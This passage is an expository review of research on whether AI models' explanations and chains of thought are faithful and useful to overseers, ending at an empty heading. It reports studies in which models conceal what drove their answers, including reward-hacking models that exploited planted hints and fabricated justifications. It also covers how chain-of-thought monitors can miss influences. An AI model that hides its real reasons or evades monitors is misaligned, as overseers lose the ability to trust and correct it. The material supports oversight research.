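# Evaluating whether model explanations are useful to human overseers even when they are not faithful

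## Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

A large language model that reads a patient's record and answers "heart disease" can also explain why, before or after giving the answer. It generates the explanation the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons match what led to the answer. Experiments have often found that they don't. An inaccurate explanation can still help someone predict what the model will do next, and an accurate one may not help at all. Anyone who uses explanations to oversee a model therefore has to measure their usefulness directly, by comparing how well people work with and without them.

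An overseer is a person or an AI system that checks a model's behaviour and can act on the results. Examples include a physician who may overrule a model's diagnosis, an auditor who examines a model before a hospital buys it, and a second AI model that reads the first one's work and raises an alarm. The *reader* is whoever uses an explanation to judge a model or predict its behaviour, and the *explained model* is the model being judged or predicted (many papers write "reference model" or "target model").

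*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that assesses two patients for heart disease and gives them different diagnoses, although their profiles differ only in age. In a version filled in with details from the paper's test records, both patients are men with chest pain that does not look like heart pain, normal blood pressure, normal cholesterol and a flat ST segment (a stretch of the electrocardiogram that doctors read for signs of poor blood supply to the heart). The model answers "heart disease" for the man aged 65 and "no heart disease" for the man aged 45. It gives the same answers every time, so chance cannot explain the difference.

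### What counts as an explanation

The word "explanation" covers texts produced in quite different ways. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. For the 65-year-old, the model might write several pages in which it considers the chest pain, drops a first guess and counts the risk factors. The model draws on this text as it continues writing, so a chain of thought can help produce the answer as well as explain it.

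Overseers outside the company that built a model seldom see its raw chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns it for Claude models. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newer models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with a summary on request. In that guide's sample, which asks for the capital of France, the short first-person summary mentions perhaps adding some of the city's "charm", but the six-word answer includes none. Models whose weights anyone can download are an exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host its open-weight gpt-oss models to return the raw text unless a request excludes it.

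A provider's summary is a separate kind of explanation from the chain of thought. Errors can enter when the model writes down its reasoning or when a second model condenses it. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but outside readers have no raw text to compare them with.

A *post-hoc explanation* is a justification that the model writes after it has given its answer, usually because someone asked why. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes two forms that a model's account of itself can take besides a paragraph of reasons: a list of the words in the input that mattered most, and a what-if, such as "had the patient been 45, I would have answered no". The what-if is useful to an overseer because anyone with access to the model can change the input and check whether the answer changes as described.

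Interpretability tools produce explanations without asking the model for its reasons. They read its activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as the long lists of numbers that the model computes between the words going in and the words coming out. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, worked with three such tools:

- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small set of active features, each with a short description in words.
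- An activation oracle is a model that researchers have trained to answer ordinary questions about an activation.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free description of an activation.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built the natural-language autoencoder from two language models. The first turns an activation into text, the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text, and training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction. The resulting texts, in the paper's words, "read as plausible interpretations of model internals". The text for the 65-year-old might be "elderly patient, risk rising with age". It would be more directly linked to the model's internals than a post-hoc paragraph, but a language model still wrote it, and it can be wrong.

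### Three relations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, objected that researchers in natural language processing were conflating two qualities. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. Agarwal and colleagues define the terms in the same way, calling an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model" and plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding". A third quality, *usefulness*, is how much better a reader performs a specified oversight task with the explanation than without it.

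Faithfulness depends on whether an explanation matches the model's computation. Whether "his age tipped the balance" is faithful depends on what happened in the model when it diagnosed the 65-year-old, regardless of who reads the explanation. Plausibility depends on the reader's impression, so a cardiologist and a layman can disagree about the same sentence without either being mistaken. Usefulness depends on how much the explanation helps a reader perform a task, and this varies with the task and with what the reader already knows. A reader who has seen only the older man's record can use "his age tipped the balance" to guess the model's answer for the younger man, but a reader who has seen both records and both answers learns nothing about this pair from it.

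Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness also differ in how hard they are to measure. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, and usefulness by comparing results on a task with and without the explanations. Faithfulness has no such test, because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes this as an open problem, with researchers using proxies that rest on different assumptions and give verdicts that vary across tasks and models. Asking people doesn't solve the problem either. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation, and human ratings measure plausibility instead.

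Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each contributes independently, which justifies deleting the supposedly important words to see whether the answer changes. Researchers have mostly used these assumptions to find counter-examples, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect this to continue because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation may be faithful enough for one task or region of inputs but not for others.

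Language models easily produce plausible explanations. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to their training, first on text that people wrote and then on the preferences of human raters, who reward answers that sound coherent. They illustrate the danger with an imaginary model that predicts epilepsy. It cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, which reassures the physician, who accepts the prediction, but the model actually relied on the day of the week of the appointment. In another of their examples, a student asks for the value of 5!, and a faithful account of how the model got 120 (it may simply have memorised the number) teaches the student nothing, while the textbook multiplication shows how to work it out. They conclude that an explanation's value depends on the user's goals, and that medicine, finance and law need faithfulness while education needs plausibility. However,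 the student wants to learn arithmetic, whereas an overseer wants to learn about the model or the reliability of its answers, so sorting explanations by field does little to show whether an overseer needs them to be faithful.

A thought experiment in Jacovi and Goldberg comes closer to the overseer's position. A system highlights the words that supposedly drove each of a model's answers, but it actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones and do better at their work, even though the highlights are unfaithful by design. The paper concludes that users' success at their own task is no evidence of faithfulness. The argument is sound, because the highlights carry information about whether the answer is correct but not about how the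 model reached it.

Mayne and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and they measure faithfulness by the improvement in prediction. This conflicts less with the view above than it appears to, because the user of the highlighting system is trying to get the right answer, while an observer in Mayne and colleagues' study is trying to predict the model's answer, right or wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list, among existing approaches to faithfulness, a test in which people use the explanation to simulate the model's decisions. However, an explanation can pass a prediction test while being unfaithful.

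### Four explanations of one diagnosis

Suppose that someone could read the model's computation in full and found that the predicted risk rises with age. At 65 the risk is high enough that the flat ST segment changes the answer to "heart disease", but at 45 it is not. Suppose also that an overseer sees the older man's record and the model's answer, and has to predict the model's answer for the younger man. Without an explanation, the overseer can only guess. The table gives four invented explanations that the overseer might receive.

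| | Useful for this prediction | Useless for this prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "His age tipped the balance. With the same findings in a man of 45 I would have answered no." | "Activity along direction 2,113 in layer 31 passed its threshold and raised the score of the answer 'heart disease'." |
| **Unfaithful** | "A man of his age has probably retired and stopped exercising, and the inactivity decided it." | "The flat ST segment decided it. That finding means heart disease at any age." |

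The explanation based on age is faithful because age was the deciding factor, and useful because it gives the reader that factor and the direction of its effect.

Even if the sentence about layer 31 is correct to the last digit, a physician cannot connect it with anything in the record and is still left guessing. The same sentence would be useful to an engineer who knew that direction 2,113 tracks the patient's age.

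The explanation that cites retirement is unfaithful, since the model computed nothing about work or exercise. The reader still reasons that a man of 45 probably has a job and moves about, and correctly predicts "no heart disease". The prediction is right because retirement is correlated with age. For a 65-year-old postman who walks ten miles a day, the same explanation would lead the reader to a wrong prediction. A test would expose the fault only if it included cases like this, where the false reason and the true one lead to different predictions. The sample heart record that Mayne and colleagues print has no entry for occupation or exercise habits, so the retirement explanation could keep getting perfect scores on records of that kind.

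The explanation that cites the ST segment sounds medical, and a physician might well find it the most convincing of the four. But both men have a flat ST segment, so the reader wrongly predicts "heart disease" for the younger man. The explanation is worse than none, because a guess would have been right some of the time. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) calls the two faults combined here suppression, when an explanation understates a factor that had influence, and inflation, when it overstates one.

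Real models produce explanations of this last sort. Mayne and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. All five AI models that served as readers had relied on the stated principle and wrongly predicted that it would drive straight on.

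### What an overseer wants from an explanation

Explanations can do more than help people predict a model's behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) mentions users and auditors using them to anticipate, debug and contest a model's decisions, and to look for signs of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It adds that the explanations must causally track the model's behaviour. Overseers have roughly four jobs, and an explanation that helps with one may be no help with another.

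An overseer predicting behaviour wants to know what the model will do on new cases. For example, a hospital that has tried the heart model on pensioners and now plans to use it on people in their forties wants to know what answers it will give for the younger patients. Whether those answers are medically correct is a separate question.

Detecting misconduct means looking for a specified behaviour that the overseer does not want. Suppose the patient's record includes an earlier doctor's verdict, the instructions tell the model to ignore it, and the model copies it anyway. One line in the chain of thought, such as "the old note already has the answer", is enough to flag the copying, even if the medical reasoning around it is made up. The reader is often an AI system, usually called a *monitor*, that goes through large numbers of transcripts.

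The physician with the 65-year-old patient needs to catch wrong answers. Telling her that "his age tipped the balance" does not help her determine whether he has heart disease. An explanation that cites a blood pressure reading she can see is wrong would help her more. The random highlights also worked well for catching wrong answers, although they were not faithful at all.

When a model does something odd, its developer has to find the cause before fixing it. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which Google's Gemma-3-27B, asked to explain a piece of code, misstated the range of numbers that a function called randomNum could return. It made this error in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the function's two parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The explanation that the parameter names caused the error is a claim about behaviour, which anyone can test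 by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues say explicitly that they are not describing the model's internal computation. The test was easy once somebody had thought of the names. Similarly, a developer who already suspects that a patient's age affects a model's output can change the age in the record and run the model again. Developers most need an explanation when nobody has yet suspected the cause.

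## How far convincing explanations depart from the model's actual reasons

To tell whether an explanation leaves out the cause of an answer, researchers need to know the cause, so they plant one. They add a hint to a question, confirm that it changes the model's answer, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Much of the evidence that models give convincing but unfaithful explanations comes from this planted-hint test.

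### The planted-hint test

An imaginary exam question from Anthropic illustrates the test: which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases the risk of cancer?

1. The researcher asks the question and records the model's answer, say obesity.
2. The researcher asks it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is fish.
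3. The researcher keeps the case only if the model now answers "fish". If it answers "obesity" both times, the cue had no visible effect and the explanation has nothing to report.
4. The researcher, or more often a second language model acting as a judge, reads the explanation and decides whether it mentions the cue.

The score is the share of kept cases in which the explanation mentions the hint. The kept cases are only those in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and a few of those switches may be accidents, since a model whose answers vary between attempts will sometimes choose "fish" by chance. A low score is still good evidence that explanations leave out something that mattered, but a high score is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because an explanation that mentions the professor may be wrong about everything else.

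In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by reordering the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct one always had the same letter, for example B. The models often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for the wrong answers (described in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, 2025).

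In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) on Anthropic's Alignment Science team applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Some hints were more troubling than a professor's opinion, such as one that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave the answer, and let the model decide whether to use it. Claude mentioned hints of this kind in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

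The team also tried to raise the rate by training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, on the theory that relying more on its written reasoning would lead it to disclose more there. The rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, the team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. Choosing those answers is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task as intended. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios they admitted it less than 2% of the time. Often they made up a case for the wrong answer instead. On the cancer question, for example, such a model would argue at length that fish is dangerous.

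These rates come from two early-2025 models answering multiple-choice questions, and they don't measure how current systems behave. Anthropic adds that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and that a model might be unable to hide its reasons on harder tasks that require it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later modified the hint experiment with this in mind.

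### Tampering with the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the model's chain of thought while keeping the question the same. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning has been cut or corrupted, the reasoning probably did not produce the answer. In one question, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue. It then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Because the edit changed its answer, the model was using its written reasoning on this question.

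Researchers ran a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. Its chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The model's reliance on this reasoning did not track how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the model depended on it more than it did on any other task except algebra. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion one did, perhaps because the larger model could already answer without help.

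Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning helps the model in ways a reader cannot see. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone was not helping. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing. However, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which applied similar tests across several languages, found that paraphrases altered much of the text despite instructions to preserve its meaning. They changed the answer in 16% of cases, compared with 8% when one word was swapped for its opposite. A changed answer after a paraphrase may therefore mean that the paraphrase damaged the content.

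All these tests measure whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues note that this is different from whether the reasoning accurately describes why the model gave that answer. A model can choose an answer first and then describe its reasons accurately, or it can follow its written steps while leaving out something else that influenced its answer.

### Comparing the reasons given with the reasons that mattered

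Planted hints are artificial, but ordinary prompts also contain details that can influence a model's answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) looked for these influences by editing facts already in the question. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' sexes, it preferred the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mostly cited traits, skills and age, and none cited gender in either version.

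To turn this comparison into a score, Matton and colleagues have a second language model list the concepts in a question, such as age, gender and personality, and write new versions in which one concept at a time changes or disappears. Each concept then gets two numbers:

- Its *causal effect* is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they separate.
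- Its *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason.

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the causal effects of its concepts and their explanation-implied effects. It approaches 1 when the explanations cite concepts in line with their influence, and it turns negative when they favour the less influential ones. In the nursing example, the swap raised the probability of choosing the first applicant from 0.26 to 0.70. Its causal effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, while the explanation-implied effect of gender is 0.

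Matton and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias and others hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations misstated which evidence had influenced the answer. They argue that such patterns are at least as important as the score. An employer who learns that a model's explanations hide the influence of gender can stop using it to compare men with women, whereas a low score is only a general reason to be wary. The method tests only the concepts that the second model lists, so it could miss an influence such as the order of the two applicants.

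A planted-hint score doesn't measure how convincing the explanations were. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters to explain their own classifications, either by picking out the important words or by giving a changed input that would have led to a different answer. The explanations largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully follow the models' decision process. Randl and colleagues suggest that a list of important words is the model's prediction, based on its training data, of what an explanation would be.

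Some of the changed inputs did not change the model's answer at all, which is a more basic fault but easy to detect by running the model on them. Randl and colleagues propose generating many candidates and keeping those that pass this check, which gave them explanations that were both plausible and valid.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) reports the more encouraging finding that, across six versions of Google's Gemma 2, the models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones. GPT-4o rated the explanations' plausibility on six criteria, such as clarity and sufficient detail. The faithfulness measure relied on *activation patching*, in which researchers run a model on an input and save its activations. They then run it on an altered input that calls for the opposite answer, put the saved activations back one at a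 time, and measure how far each one restores the original output. This maps the parts of the computation that support that output. Yeo and colleagues made one map for the model's answer and another for its post-hoc explanation, and used the similarity of the two maps to measure faithfulness.

Yeo and colleagues compared only six models, and they themselves urge caution. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions did better on both measures, which could produce the correlation across models even if, within any one model, smoother explanations were no more faithful than clumsier ones. An overseer usually has a single model and has to decide whether to believe what it has just written. The maps also show only that an answer and an explanation draw on the same parts of the computation, and a false explanation could pass that test. The finding of Yeo and colleagues is therefore compatible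 with that of Randl and colleagues.

### Answers that settle before the reasoning ends

The chains of thought in Lanham and colleagues' experiments averaged four sentences. Reasoning models now write hundreds or thousands of words, and several studies from 2026 look at what point in the text the answer becomes fixed.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. They used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. They also interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. Finally, they gave the text so far to a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which either named the answer the model had committed to or replied that the text did not yet show one. When the probe correctly predicts the final answer long before the monitor does, the model is writing out deliberation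 without disclosing a conclusion already present in its activations. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

They found a lot of it on easy questions. On MMLU-Redux, a collection of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe was accurate from the start for both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while the monitor became accurate only later. When R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option more than 90% probability from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

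On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's and the monitor's accuracy started closer together and rose at more similar rates than on MMLU-Redux. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the two rates. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's reasoning was partly performative even on the hard questions.

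Steps in which R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden realisation were about twice as common in responses where the probe was not highly confident throughout. Readers can therefore treat these steps as evidence that the question was difficult for the model. However, the steps do not reliably show when the model changed its mind, because the researchers found no consistent link in timing between them and shifts in the probe's confidence.

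Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models after every sentence of reasoning and made them answer. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote on average another 760 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the last change. It almost never changed its answer when choosing which software tool to use, but it did so at least once in about 80% of mathematics problems with numeric answers, so the claim that models decide early fits tool choice much better than mathematics.

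Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern in several model families in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. The models shift sharply from passing guesses to a stable answer, often within a single step, and the steps that follow don't change the answer's probability. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues could predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations in the opposite direction, the decision flipped in between 7% and 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. This comes closer to showing rationalisation than early prediction does, because the researchers caused the decision themselves and the model supplied reasons for it.

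An answer that never changes does not prove that the reasoning was for show, because the model may be using the reasoning to check a correct first guess. An answer decoded from a model's activations is also not always a decision. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, the probe favoured the answer that fits version 2 of the programming language Python, then changed when the model identified in its written reasoning that the question was about version 3. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model whose internals favoured one answer while its written derivation arrived at a value that matched none of the options. It also warns that the logit lens, which it uses to translate activations into likely next words, may detect a leaning towards an answer word but miss knowledge of the solution.

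### Omission and falsehood

Barez and colleagues use evidence of this kind to argue that chain of thought should be kept for communication but never relied on as an explanation without further checks. They count a chain of thought as faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose all the factors that mattered. Current chains of thought often fail each of these requirements. A model may, for example, write that the long side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later without mentioning the change. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought, they estimate that about a quarter treated it as a way of interpreting the model. Among the medical papers, 16 out of 42 did. The soundness requirement is odd for oversight, though, because a model that reasons badly and reports this accurately would count as unfaithful,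 even though its report would be very valuable to an overseer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the planted-hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A written account has to compress a computation spread across a whole network, so it will leave things out. When they repeated the test on three small models, it classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then examined the same chains using other methods.

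Zaman and Srivastava generated many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this chance came close to 90% at *k* = 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. With hints placed in metadata or marked with black squares, extra chains made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but the measure cannot fall as *k* grows. If one chain in ten mentions the hint, the chance of at least one mention among 16 independent chains is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, but someone who reads a single chain still has only a 10% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

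Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument uses *causal mediation analysis*, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. For the direct route, they add the hint to the question but keep the chain of thought that the model wrote without it. For the indirect route, they remove the hint but supply the chain that the model wrote under its influence. With the professor hint, these chains raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three models, even when they never mentioned the hint. The text therefore influenced the answer and was more than a justification added afterwards. One weakness is the judge that decided which chains mentioned the hint. By their own count, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their other tests on chains that contained no wording from the hint, and their findings held.

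An example from Barez and colleagues makes it possible to try both arguments on one transcript. The question asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, and the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". Suppose that the model writes:

1. The perimeter is the sum of the three sides.
2. The third side is the square root of 5² + 12² = 169, which is 13 cm.
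3. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 cm.

This explanation fails the standard of Barez and colleagues. Its sum is wrong, it doesn't mention the planted line, and the model's answer may not depend on the second step. One could test this dependence by changing 13 to 14 in that step and checking whether the model still answers 32.

Zaman and Srivastava would reply that the missing mention proves little and that the hint may influence the answer through the text. It probably does. Given these three steps without the planted line, the model would likely answer 32, because the last step states that answer. But the explanation is still unfaithful, because the last step presents 32 as the result of an addition that comes to 30, when the model copied the number. Mediation analysis measures whether a text influences the answer, and a false statement can influence it too.

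Now suppose the planted line gives the correct total of 30, and a weak model would have answered 28 without it. The third step becomes 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Every line of the explanation is true, but the planted-hint test still classes it as unfaithful because the planted line changed the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. This explanation is much better described as incomplete than as false, since the model may have done everything it describes and used the planted line only to decide on the total.

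The true version can be a bigger problem for an overseer. Anyone who adds the three numbers will see that 32 is wrong, even without knowing that the prompt contained a hint. The version that ends in 30 has no error to catch, so a reader who used it to predict how the model would handle the next triangle, with no total supplied, would expect a correct answer and could easily be wrong.

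## Deciding what the explanation must help an overseer do

Suppose a total planted in the prompt influences a model's answer to a sum, and the model's explanation doesn't mention it. The omission misleads a reader who wants to predict the model's answer to the next sum, but does no harm to one who only needs to check this sum. Researchers who test usefulness must therefore first define the task, the reader, what the reader sees, and the baseline, which is how well the same reader does without the explanation.

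A hospital that wants to know whether its heart model's explanations are "helpful" needs a more specific question to test. It could measure how often physicians who have seen an older patient's record and diagnosis correctly predict the model's diagnosis for a younger patient with the same findings. If the hospital worries that the model copies earlier doctors' diagnoses, it needs a different test. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures prediction and detection separately.

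Explanations change before they reach the reader, so it matters which version the reader sees. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four *access tiers* in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*: the model's internal activations (Tier I), the raw chain of thought (Tier II), a processed version such as a provider's summary (Tier III), and the explanation shown to users (Tier IV). A summary may drop the hesitation and backtracking that a monitor would need, so a good result with the raw chain of thought may not hold for summaries.

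*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. The baseline group, which sees no explanations, should therefore see the same answers as the group that does. Otherwise the comparison will mix the explanation's effect on readers with its effect on the accuracy of the answers. Answers and explanations also vary between runs, so each case needs more than one run.

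### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by how closely they match real use.

An *application-grounded* evaluation tests real users on a real task. For the heart model, cardiologists would diagnose patients with and without its explanations, and researchers would count the errors the cardiologists caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success in such a test as strong evidence because it measures performance on the task the system is meant for. They also recommend comparing the model's explanations with ones written by people. If a colleague's note helps a cardiologist more than the model's explanation does, the model's explanation could be improved. These tests are expensive, and a result for cardiologists may not hold for nurses.

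A *human-grounded* evaluation keeps the human readers but simplifies the task, often so that people without expert training can do it. This allows larger samples and suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand under time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest having people predict a model's output or work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output. They also suggest having people choose the better of two explanations, but this measures plausibility and can favor a misleading explanation. A good result on the prediction task shows that people can use the explanation, but a busy cardiologist may still ignore it.

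A *functionally-grounded* evaluation scores explanations on a formal proxy, such as how few factors they mention, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy, and acceptable when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. Without that validation, explanations that score better may not help anyone work better.

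AI readers are hard to place in this scheme because they can be either proxies or real users. An AI system that stands in for a physician is a proxy, so researchers need to check that its results match those of physicians. But if the hospital will use an AI monitor to screen diagnoses, testing that monitor on real records tests the real user.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also expect the explanation a task requires to depend on how much time and expertise the reader has, and on whether the reader is judging one decision or a general pattern. A nurse may have a minute to judge one diagnosis, while an auditor looking for bias across thousands of diagnoses may have days. An evaluation should give its readers the time they would have in practice.

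### The case for usefulness without faithfulness

Every explanation leaves things out, but an omission harms an overseer only if it hides something the task requires. A monitor looking for copied diagnoses needs the line that mentions the old note, but doesn't need to know exactly how much weight the model gave to cholesterol. Zaman and Srivastava dispute that an unmentioned hint makes an explanation unfaithful, but this test for harm applies whether or not they are right.

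Scientific theories and models often contain deliberate distortions, called idealizations, such as the frictionless planes physicists use in calculations. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, distinguishes legitimate idealizations of this kind from deceptive explanations.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observe that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down as text and reads it back. Any long enough series of steps that each depend on the last must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which works as the model's memory. If planning a cyberattack takes many such steps, some of the planning has to appear in the text, even if the model misstates its purpose there.

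This does not guarantee that anyone can read it. Korbak and colleagues expect people usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. Models also often reveal more than they have to, with remarks such as "Let's hack".

Some tasks do require faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the case of a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An explanation that misstates the model's reason fails at this task. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly holds that a post-hoc explanation can help someone understand how things in a model's domain are connected, but not why the model behaves as it does. The first kind of understanding may be enough for predicting a diagnosis,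 but a developer looking for the cause of an error needs the second.

### When necessary reasoning still omits an influence

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested the argument that hard tasks force reasoning into the text. They object that a model may need written reasoning to reach an answer without needing it for the particular factor that a monitor is looking for. They distinguish four levels:

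- **Level 0:** the model may be able to reach the answer without written reasoning.
- **Level 1:** the model needs written reasoning to reach the answer, but the factor may affect the answer separately.
- **Level 2:** the factor cannot affect the answer separately from the written reasoning.
- **Level 3:** the model must devote many consecutive steps mainly to the factor.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, diagnosed thyroid conditions from patient records. The researchers removed one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model diagnosed correctly. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, at least (0.50 − 0.40)/0.50, or 20%, of the correct diagnoses made with the fact depended on it. The researchers counted a case as Level 1 only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis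 without written reasoning.

In those cases, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a record field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never used either fact as a reason. When the researchers took reasoning the model had written without the fact and added the fact only for the answer, it had about 7% of its full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Both facts therefore worked mostly by changing the reasoning, which means these failures reached Level 2.

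The results come from harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, but they show that the necessity argument was too broad. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at Level 3 when enough steps are involved. They think Emmons and colleagues (2025), who measured perfect or nearly perfect monitoring, were probably testing at that level. A patient's sex can influence a diagnosis even if the model never mentions it, but a plan to sabotage a computer system probably takes many steps. An overseer who relies on the necessity argument has to estimate how much reasoning the unwanted behaviour itself requires.

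### Rare failures

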